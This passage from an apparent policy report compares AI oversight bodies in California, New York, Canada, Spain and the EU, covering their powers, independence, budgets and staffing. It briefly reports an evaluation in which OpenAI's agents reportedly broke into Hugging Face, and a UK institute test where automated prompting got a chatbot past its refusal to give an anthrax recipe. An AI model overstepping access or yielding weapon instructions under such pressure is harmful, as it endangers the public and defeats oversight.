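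An earlier version of the bill gave officials more to do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* lists provisions removed to address opponents' concerns, including mandatory independent audits from 2030 and a power for the Attorney General to issue regulations. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

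SB 53 was less demanding of developers than SB 1047 in almost every respect, so the lack of an agency may have had little to do with its success. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, although Newsom was himself proposing AI kill switches by September 2026.

### How New York's governor added an office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version did not create an AI office. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required developers to make their safety documents available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, and to hire an independent auditor every year.

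Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time she had to act on the bill, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed it on 19 December but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). By then she had a deal with legislators to change it through a chapter amendment, a second bill that New York legislators can agree to pass after the governor signs the first. Newsom did not have this option in 2024 because California's two-year legislative session had ended, so he could only sign or veto.

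The chapter amendment became law on 27 March 2026 and replaced the act's whole text. Companies gained a good deal. The amendment dropped the compulsory audits and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also removed the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model, and moved the law's start to 1 January 2027. The governor's side gained an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

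Hochul's negotiation weakened developers' duties but strengthened the state's ability to supervise them, whereas bargaining in California had weakened both. Most of New York's remaining duties match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bigger difference is that New York has an office responsible for reading developers' reports.

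### What the New York office can do

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, gives the office three useful tools. It can write regulations, including new reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It receives a summary, normally every three months, of each large developer's assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. It also keeps a register, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement naming its main owners and pays its share of the scheme's costs.

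The law gives the office no grounds to refuse a developer that files accurate information and pays, so the register does not work as a licence. The law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, but the office can fine an unregistered company only $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year. The Attorney General has to sue for the larger penalties.

This divides enforcement between the governor, who chooses the head of DFS with the state Senate's consent, and the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately. An Attorney General could therefore keep suing under a governor who had lost interest in AI. But the incident reports go to the office, which only has to "consider" passing them on, and they are exempt from public records requests. An uncooperative office could leave the Attorney General with little more than what companies publish.

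DFS may not scrutinize AI developers as closely as it does financial firms. The act requires developers to submit specified documents but has no provisions for inspecting their records or testing their models. The department's experience is in finance, and, as Alston & Bird points out, it now oversees large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. The National Law Review does expect similar scrutiny, with detailed document requests and comprehensive reviews, because the department has enforced its cybersecurity rules aggressively.

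Housing the office in DFS does have some practical advantages. DFS already collects its running costs from the firms it supervises, and the RAISE Act copies that arrangement. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) suggests that a platform financial regulators already use could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. A new standalone office would have had to create its own channel.

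### DIGIT by late 2026

The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. The announcement came almost six months after the final law and a little over three months before the law takes effect.

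DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced her own unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither DIGIT nor the new unit had enforced the act by early December, because the act's duties had not begun.

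Hochul also launched a state research centre at Binghamton University in November to test frontier systems independently (Daws 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). New York is therefore separating the testers from the regulator, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for Britain. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

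Some legislators already think the office is too weak. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a second bill, introduced at the end of October by State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. Companies would report quarterly on how much of their AI research they had automated.

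Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told the publication that officials now depend heavily on information that companies volunteer and on employees who risk their careers by speaking out. The licensed examiners would restore, in a stronger form, the outside audits that were removed in negotiation with the governor. Under the bill, an office that hired its first full-time employee in September would also gain a power over computing that no other body in this section has.

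### Canada's commissioner and the minister

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. One part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, which the government would define later by regulation. Section 33 would have let the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry designate a senior official of the ministry as AI and Data Commissioner to help enforce the act. The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated, which could include any power under the act except making regulations.

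The minister could have ordered a company to hand over records, carry out an audit or pay for an independent one, and stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The cabinet could also have set up a system of fines.

Critics objected mainly to who would hold these powers. The minister in charge was also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow, and the commissioner would have reported to that minister. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was among those who argued that the act lacked independent oversight. The commissioner might have hesitated to stop a product from a company that the ministry was subsidising, and the public could not have known whether the minister had intervened.

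The government replied in a 2023 companion paper that in such a new field, enforcement and policy had to develop together for the first few years, under the minister's direction. There is a reasonable case for this, since officials who enforce a vague law learn quickly where it fails, and ministers can use what they learn. But the bill set no date or procedure for making the commissioner independent. In autumn 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to strengthen the commissioner's role.

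The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends the session and any unfinished government bills, so the bill died without Parliament having voted against the commissioner. It had been before Parliament for two and a half years, partly because it combined the AI rules with a rewrite of the country's privacy law and partly because critics wanted so much of the AI part changed. A bill that drew less criticism might have passed before the political crisis.

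The Canadian AI Safety Institute had opened eight weeks earlier, in November 2024, in the same ministry. It needed no bill, so the end of the session didn't affect it. The institute researches AI risks but cannot give companies orders, and Canada lost the body that might have done so. Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney's government appointed as the country's first AI minister in 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

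### Spain's agency before its law

Spain's parliament authorised an AI supervisory agency in December 2021, as part of the 2022 budget law. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act eight months earlier, and the draft already required each member state to name national authorities. Spain didn't have to wait for the final text, because EU countries decide how to organise their administrations. By using the budget law, parliament also avoided a separate fight over an agency bill, much as the US Congress did when it created the National AI Advisory Committee through a defence bill.

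Spain's caretaker cabinet approved the charter of the *Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial* (AESIA) in Royal Decree 729/2023 on 22 August 2023, a month after a general election. A caretaker government in Spain can't send bills to parliament, but it can carry out a law that parliament has already passed. The agency began work in A Coruña in 2024, and the EU AI Act came into force that August.

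The decree created AESIA but could not by itself create the rules it would enforce, so the agency spent its first months mainly on preparation and guidance for companies. The EU act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which will probably be most of AESIA's work, do not apply yet. The EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models, so AESIA has no direct authority over the frontier developers that the American state laws target.

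AESIA's power to fine also depends on Spanish legislation, because the EU act leaves member states to set the penalties. In March 2025 the Spanish government published a draft law that would make AESIA the default supervisor but assign some fields to existing regulators, such as biometric systems to the data protection agency and credit scoring to the central bank.

AESIA has its own legal personality, budget and staff, which Canada's commissioner would not have had. But it is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, and the state secretary responsible for digitalisation and AI policy chairs its governing council, so the complaint about Canada's minister partly applies to Spain too.

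### The six powers compared

In the table, "Yes" means that the AI body itself holds the power. Where another official holds it, the table names that official.

| Power | California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, DIGIT | Canada, Bill C-27 (died) | Spain, AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Attorney General | Emergency Services receives set reports | Yes, and can add reporting duties | Minister, who could delegate | Yes, under the EU act |
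| Compel testing | Yearly outside audit | No | No | Minister could order an audit | Yes, once the high-risk duties apply |
| License or approve | No | No | No, registration only | No | No |
| Block or withdraw | Attorney General, through a court | No | No | Minister, who could delegate | Yes, under the EU act |
| Fine | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | Small fines; Attorney General sues for large ones | Under cabinet regulations | Depends on Spanish law |
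| Make binding rules | Agency, with the Board's approval | No | Yes | Minister and cabinet | No |

Nobody in these four places proposed a licence for AI models. The strongest powers are those of Spain's agency, which enforces an EU law, and those proposed in a Canadian bill that never passed. Among the laws that US states have passed, New York's gives officials the most discretion, mainly because it lets them make rules.

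### What the host department added and took away

Using an existing department did not reliably get a bill passed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both did so and passed, but they also required little of developers. Canada's C-27 died even though it would have placed its commissioner inside an existing ministry. Spain created a separate agency without much trouble because the measure was part of a budget law.

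The benefit of using an existing department comes after the law passes. DIGIT, a new office inside DFS, could use the department's existing legal department, method of billing companies and procedure for writing regulations. This probably explains how it opened a register less than two months after announcing its first full-time employee. AESIA took about two and a half years from authorisation to opening, though it had no deadline to meet until the EU act was final.

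California saved more money and effort than New York, but it also gave up more expertise and authority. No office there has AI as its main job. The Office of Emergency Services can receive a report that a model deceived its developer, but by design it has no AI staff, and it cannot write a rule in response. If the report reveals a gap in the law, the legislature has to pass another bill. New York's office, by contrast, could require more information by regulation.

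The Canadian case suggests that which body oversees AI matters more than whether that body is new. An industry ministry has a reason to go easy on AI companies that a financial regulator or an emergency office doesn't have. But a financial regulator may neglect AI when a bank fails, and an emergency office may neglect it during a bad fire season.

A department can also shrink an office it houses. The RAISE Act describes DIGIT only as "an office" within DFS that reports to the superintendent and carries out the act. The text doesn't mention the name DIGIT, a director, a minimum staff or a term of office. Developers must cover the costs of administering the law, but the department decides how much to spend. A future superintendent could cut the office to two employees without asking the legislature, whereas a Spanish government would need at least a formal cabinet decision to absorb AESIA.

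## Settling independence and powers: the European Union

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill to create an AI agency, but under the EU treaties only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most laws. The elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers can amend a proposal and must agree on the final text. The Commission therefore had the first say on whether Europe would get an AI agency. It also had a stake in the decision, since any job an agency didn't do would fall to national authorities or to the Commission itself.

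Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all the Parliament's members can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse but has to give its reasons.

### The robotics agency of 2017

Mańko's *New laws needed for robots* (2017) traces the first request to a working group that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up in January 2015. The group met ten times, and the full Parliament adopted resolution 2015/2103(INL) on 16 February 2017. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Either count exceeds the 376 votes that the procedure then required.

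The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission only to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. Its staff of regulators and outside experts would have advised public authorities, monitored the use of robots across industries and recommended regulation. The agency would have had none of the six powers. It might have run a register of advanced robots, but the Parliament asked the Commission only to investigate whether a register was desirable. In most respects the agency resembled the advisory robotics commission that Ryan Calo had proposed for the United States three years earlier.

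The Parliament's firm request was for a civil liability law that would settle who pays when a robot injures someone, and the Commission could answer it without saying much about an agency. According to the National Law Review, the Commission responded on 16 May 2017 with a paper announcing several initiatives that could affect product liability and safety rules, introduce certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and fund research. The Commission did not propose the agency.

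The Commission deserves little blame for this. The EU had no AI law in 2017 for an agency to apply, and the Parliament had asked for the agency in very mild terms. The same resolution also raised a far more controversial idea, a possible legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which drew attention away from the rest.

### How the Parliament dropped its own agency

By 2020 a request from the Parliament carried more weight. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, had promised to answer such requests with a legislative proposal, subject to the usual limits on EU action. The European Commission's *Working Methods* (2019) lists follow-up to such requests among the new features of her term. If the Parliament had asked clearly for an AI agency, the Commission would have found the request harder to ignore.

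Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted the Parliament's request for a law on the ethics of AI. eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees* says he proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence and a European certificate of ethical compliance. The agency would have written common criteria for judging high-risk systems, and national authorities would have used them to assess each system.

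The Legal Affairs Committee discussed the draft on 12 May 2020. Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* reports that the centre-right, liberal, conservative and nationalist-right groups questioned the agency. García del Blanco offered to revise his text, but he told members that if they gave up on an agency, "it should only be because there is no added value", not merely to save money.

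Later that month Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, tabled amendments to remove the agency. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane Séjourné related to 2020/2012(INL)* records that he struck out the reminder of the 2017 request and the list of the agency's tasks. He asked the Commission to consider giving the work to an existing body instead, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection supervisor or its ombudsman.

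The European Parliament adopted the revised resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020).

| Task | García del Blanco's draft | Text adopted in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise how the law works across the EU | New European agency | Commission, or EU bodies chosen for the purpose |
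| Assess high-risk systems | National authorities, using the agency's criteria | National authorities |
| Ethical certificate | Agency designs it | National authorities issue it |
| Act as a centre of expertise | Agency, through guidance and exchanges with interested groups | Commission |

The Commission never had to refuse an agency in 2020 because a parliamentary committee blocked the request first. Parliament had asked for an agency three years earlier, but the members who objected belonged to groups that together held a majority. The final text allowed for an agency but did not request one, and six months later the Commission assigned the task to itself and the national authorities.

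### The Meroni limit

A strong agency would also have run into a legal limit dating from 1958. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, ran the European Coal and Steel Community. It let two private-law bodies in Brussels manage its scheme to even out scrap metal prices across member countries. Meroni, an Italian steel company, went to the Court of Justice after these bodies charged it a levy.

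The Court ruled for Meroni, holding that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if judges can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to let the new body make economic policy. The treaty had divided power among particular institutions to keep them in balance, and the High Authority would upset that balance if it let someone else make its political choices. Lawyers have applied the same reasoning to EU agencies ever since.

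The Court loosened the rule in case C-270/12, decided on 22 January 2014. An EU law of 2012 let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an agency in Paris, restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike down ESMA's power. Deciding whether a market is in danger takes judgment, which a strict reading of Meroni might have barred ESMA from exercising.

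The judges upheld the power because the law limited it closely. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, its measures were temporary, and courts could review them. An agency can therefore make difficult decisions that bind companies, as long as the legislature spells out when it may do so and what it must consider.

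Applied to AI, this would allow an agency to demand documents, run set tests or fine a company for missing a deadline. A broad power to withdraw a model whenever officials think it necessary would be much easier to challenge. Yet legislatures rarely have good enough evidence about AI risks to write precise conditions in advance. In medicine, the EU has long handled this problem by having the European Medicines Agency assess new drugs and the Commission formally authorise them.

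Even so, Meroni did not force the EU to put AI enforcement inside the Commission. In May 2024, the month the Council gave final approval to the AI Act, the EU adopted a law creating an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt. It has its own legal personality, will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial firms, and can fine them. Legislators could have created an AI agency with similar powers, though it would have taken longer and needed more money.

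### Four texts on one body

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Under its proposal, national authorities would enforce the Act, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would help them apply it consistently. The Commission would chair the Board, and its members would be representatives of those authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. The proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose models.

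Two months later, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, objected to the Commission's dominant role. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a body free of political influence that could act on its own initiative. They also had an interest in the outcome, because they wanted data protection authorities to become the national supervisors of AI. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) went further. After consulting interested groups, they drafted terms of reference for a full European agency and compared it with the Board.

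The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position kept the Board but gave national governments control of it. A member state's representative would chair it, and the Commission would have no vote. The Board would also have a say in the Commission's detailed rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) called the result a "delicate balance".

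The Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). By then general-purpose models had become the most contested part of the law. The members wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with legal personality, based in Brussels. National authorities would have controlled its management board, and the Commission would have had a non-voting seat.

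The Parliament's Office was more independent than the other proposed bodies, but it was not very powerful. According to Digital Policy Alert, it would have monitored how authorities applied the law, issued guidance and coordinated joint investigations. It would also have kept in regular contact with the developers of large models. National authorities would still have issued the orders and fines. French and Spanish authorities could have reached different conclusions about the same model, and the Office would have mediated between them.

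Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets these three texts side by side, as they stood in negotiations that autumn. None gave the Commission direct enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models, but the final law does.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Result, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU body | AI Board | AI Board | AI Office | AI Office and AI Board |
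| Legal personality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who leads it | Commission | A member state | Board of national authorities | Commission leads the Office; a member state chairs the Board |
| Who gives orders to companies | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities | Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other AI |
| Who gained most | Commission and national authorities | National governments | An independent body and national authorities | Commission |

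ChatGPT is probably the main reason the Commission became the enforcer for general-purpose AI models. Twenty-seven national authorities could reasonably divide up the checking of hiring software or medical devices, but it made little sense for each of them to investigate the same American model. The negotiators wanted one enforcer, and the Commission already policed competition across the EU and had started enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms in August 2023. A new agency would have needed a budget, a headquarters and a director before it could open a case.

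The negotiations nearly failed over the duties themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the developers of these models and preferred codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. The deal of 9 December kept the binding rules but applied the heaviest duties only to the most capable models.

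The Parliament therefore gave up an independent office and got binding duties on developers, enforced by a single EU body. National governments kept control of the Board and of most enforcement. The Commission gained more authority than it had asked for in 2021. The Parliament's proposed Office would have been weak, so its members may well have made a good trade if they cared more about developers' duties than about who supervised them.

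### An office the Commission created

The Commission established the European AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, seven weeks before the Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported that a leaked draft gave the Office its own budget line but left its autonomy unsettled. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), took effect in February. Hunton's *European Commission to Establish AI Office* explains that the Office is part of DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, and follows that directorate's yearly management plan.

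The Office is thus an unusual mix of the executive route and a statute. A Commission decision created it, and another could rename, split or move it. But the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which cannot give them up without a new law. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and provides that every mention of the Office means the Commission.

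The UK institute has nearly the reverse arrangement, with expert staff but no powers. If a future Commission broke up the AI Office, other officials would still have to enforce the law on general-purpose models. They might do it badly if the experts had left, and the Office's staffing was a concern from the start.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

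The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in California's vetoed SB 1047. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

If the Office suspected that a newly released model gave useful help to someone building a biological weapon, it would probably begin by talking to the developer, in what the law calls a structured dialogue. The Commission could then request the developer's own test results under Article 91. If these didn't settle the matter, the Office could consult the Board and evaluate the model itself under Article 92, through the developer's online interface or the model's source code, with help from outside experts. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an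 investigation by sending the Office an alert.

If the evaluation gave serious grounds for concern, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the risk. It could also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one faces a fine.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | 91 | Request documents and test results | Must give its legal basis and purpose |
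| Compel testing | 92 | Evaluate the model, including through source code | Must consult the Board first |
| License or approve | – | Nothing; developers only notify the Commission of systemic-risk models | Notice is due within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Block or withdraw a model | 93 | Request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developer can reply first; EU judges can change the amount |
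| Make binding rules | 51, 56 | Change the computing threshold; give a code of practice general validity | Parliament or Council can block a new threshold |

The Commission has five of the six powers. A company with €50 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, whereas New York's RAISE Act caps a first penalty at $1 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

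Article 93 gives a broad power to withdraw a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an American official could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk, and only for a limited period. Article 93 sets no such test and no time limit. Meroni makes it hard to give an agency this kind of discretion, so the Parliament's independent Office would probably have received a narrower power. Giving up independence allowed the legislators to write broader powers.

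The AI Act does not let the Commission search an AI developer's offices, although it can do so in competition cases. The Act's duties also depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may stay outside the law, even if it is the company's most capable.

Developers have had to follow the rules for new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use Articles 91 to 93 or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

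During the first year, the Office relied mainly on a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote under its supervision and published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

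### What the Digital Omnibus added

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most of the public debate was about delaying the duties for high-risk systems, which would have begun on 2 August 2026 and now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

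The amendment also moved authority to Brussels. The original Act already let the Office supervise AI systems that companies built on their own general-purpose models, but it did not stop national authorities from acting too. The Commission proposed to make the Office the only supervisor of such systems and to put it in charge of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National governments accepted the principle but wanted exceptions that would leave fields such as policing, border control, the courts and financial services to their own authorities.

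For example, OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model underneath it, so the Office supervises both. If a Spanish hospital bought software that a local company had built on OpenAI's model, a Spanish authority would normally supervise the software, because different companies made the software and the model.

The Omnibus also banned AI apps that "undress" people in photographs, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Office is mainly responsible for enforcing it when a company's chatbot runs on the company's own model. Before the ban applied, the Office's work on models had consisted mostly of checking documents and risk assessments. A ban on a specific and visible harm is easier for the public to understand, and probably easier to enforce.

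The delay and the transfer together left the EU's AI Office well ahead of the national authorities. The Office has had its full powers over models since August, while most of the rules that authorities such as Spain's AESIA were created to enforce will not apply until at least the end of 2027.

### The first months of enforcement

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for four months, and a fine that soon would have been very fast. The Digital Services Act, which DG CONNECT also enforces, gives some idea of the likely pace. The Commission opened its first formal case under that act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025.

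The early steps in an AI case are also hard to see from outside. The Office can hold a structured dialogue or request documents without announcing it, and a developer may fix a problem before a formal case opens. If a developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a fine. Months without public news are therefore weak evidence that the Office is inactive.

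OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, just before the Commission could use its powers to demand documents about such an event. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so the Commission's authority might also have depended on whether OpenAI had already released the models in Europe.

### Testing the independence objection

The privacy regulators' objection in 2021 concerned an advisory Board, but it applies with more force to an Office that can order a model off the market. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, and it also wants Europe to have its own AI industry. The AI Office has the job of helping European companies develop and adopt AI as well as regulating them. Critics of Canada's Bill C-27 had made much the same complaint about its industry minister.

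The Commission's reply starts from the treaty, which requires commissioners to be completely independent and bars them from taking instructions from any government. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The Commission has also enforced competition law for decades without a separate agency, and has fined some of the world's largest companies. That record makes it hard to call the Commission powerless or afraid of American technology firms in general.

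That reply is good on independence from national governments but weaker on independence from the Commission's own priorities. In September 2025 the Commission put off a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. In July the Financial Times had reported that the Commission was holding back its decision on X during trade talks with Washington, and the Commission fined X after the talks had produced a deal. It fined both companies in the end, so trade seems to have affected the timing more than the outcome. But a few months' delay would matter much more with a dangerous model than with a past breach of competition law.

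An independent agency would probably have resisted that kind of pressure better. A trade commissioner could not have overruled its director, and a public dispute between the two would have been embarrassing. However, independence doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be fully independent, yet for years critics accused the Irish authority, the lead regulator for many of the largest American technology companies, of moving too slowly.

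The biggest change so far has been the delays in the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed because it thought the rules were too burdensome. The Parliament and the Council agreed. An independent agency could have objected, but it could not have stopped the legislators from changing its law. Independence protects individual cases from political interference much more than it protects the rules themselves.

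The scientific panel is a partial remedy. If its experts warned that a model posed a specific risk across the EU, the Office could investigate but would not have to. But officials who did nothing would be ignoring advice from people the Commission had appointed. The panel cannot issue orders, and its warnings might never become public.

The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office, its own department, by 2 August 2028, including whether the Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it. If the Commission concluded that Europe needed an independent agency, it would also have to propose the law to create one.

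## Paying for the body and staffing it

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine a frontier model's source code, but this power is of little use unless the EU AI Office employs people with the skills to do so. A legally established agency can still fail if it lacks money, the authority to pay technical staff enough, computing power, or models to test.

In a test at the UK institute in May 2026, four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe, The Star reported. A body that runs such tests has to pay people who can build the algorithm, find the computing power to run it, and get access to the model.

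### Budgets and staff in 2025 and 2026

| | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, 2025 | £66m (year to March 2026) | About $5m from a loan, plus money from NIST | Within DG CONNECT's budget |
| Budget, 2026 | £60m (year to March 2027), before an increase announced in October | Up to $10m appropriated, plus about $5m from the loan | Within DG CONNECT's budget |
| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Enough money for 22 to 33 (estimate) | More than 125 (2025), more than 140 (2026) |
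| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025), over 100 (2026) | – | Most of the 40 or more people in the safety unit (2026) |
| Computing | Priority access to public facilities worth over £1.5bn | $0.7m to $1m a year (estimate) | – |
| Source of money | Science department's research budget | Congress, through NIST, and a federal technology fund | EU budget |

A dash means that the official sources named in this section give no separate figure. The American estimates rest on a calculation explained below.

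DSIT, the British science department that then housed the institute, planned to give it £66 million in the year to March 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Those four years add up to the £240 million in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The department intended the money to maintain current operations, so it planned no growth while the models kept getting more capable.

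When the Burnham government broke up the department in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. Computer Weekly reported that he thought a new department would take a year to settle, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the extra money covers the same four years, the institute will have £360 million, or an average of £90 million a year.

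That total happens to match the £360 million of government backing that The Star reported in May, five months before the increase, so the earlier figure must count something else, probably including money from the institute's first years. The same article mentions roughly 100 employees, which looks like a count of technical staff alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the fuller figures for August 2025, and DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts the technical staff at over 100. The £1.5 billion of computing listed on the AI Security Institute's website is the value of national facilities that other researchers also use.

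The EU AI Office's budget is harder to determine because the Office sits inside a larger directorate. Transformer puts its starting budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the UK institute began. Its staffing is clearer. In May 2024, Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* reported the original staffing plan. The Office reached that size about two years later, according to a figure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

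Only about half of those people enforce the rules. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models had 71 staff in August 2026, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units.

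### What the American figures count

Published figures for the US institute range from $10 million to $600 million because they measure different things over different periods. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget for fiscal 2026 at $15 million. That total combines the $10 million appropriation with half of a separate $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

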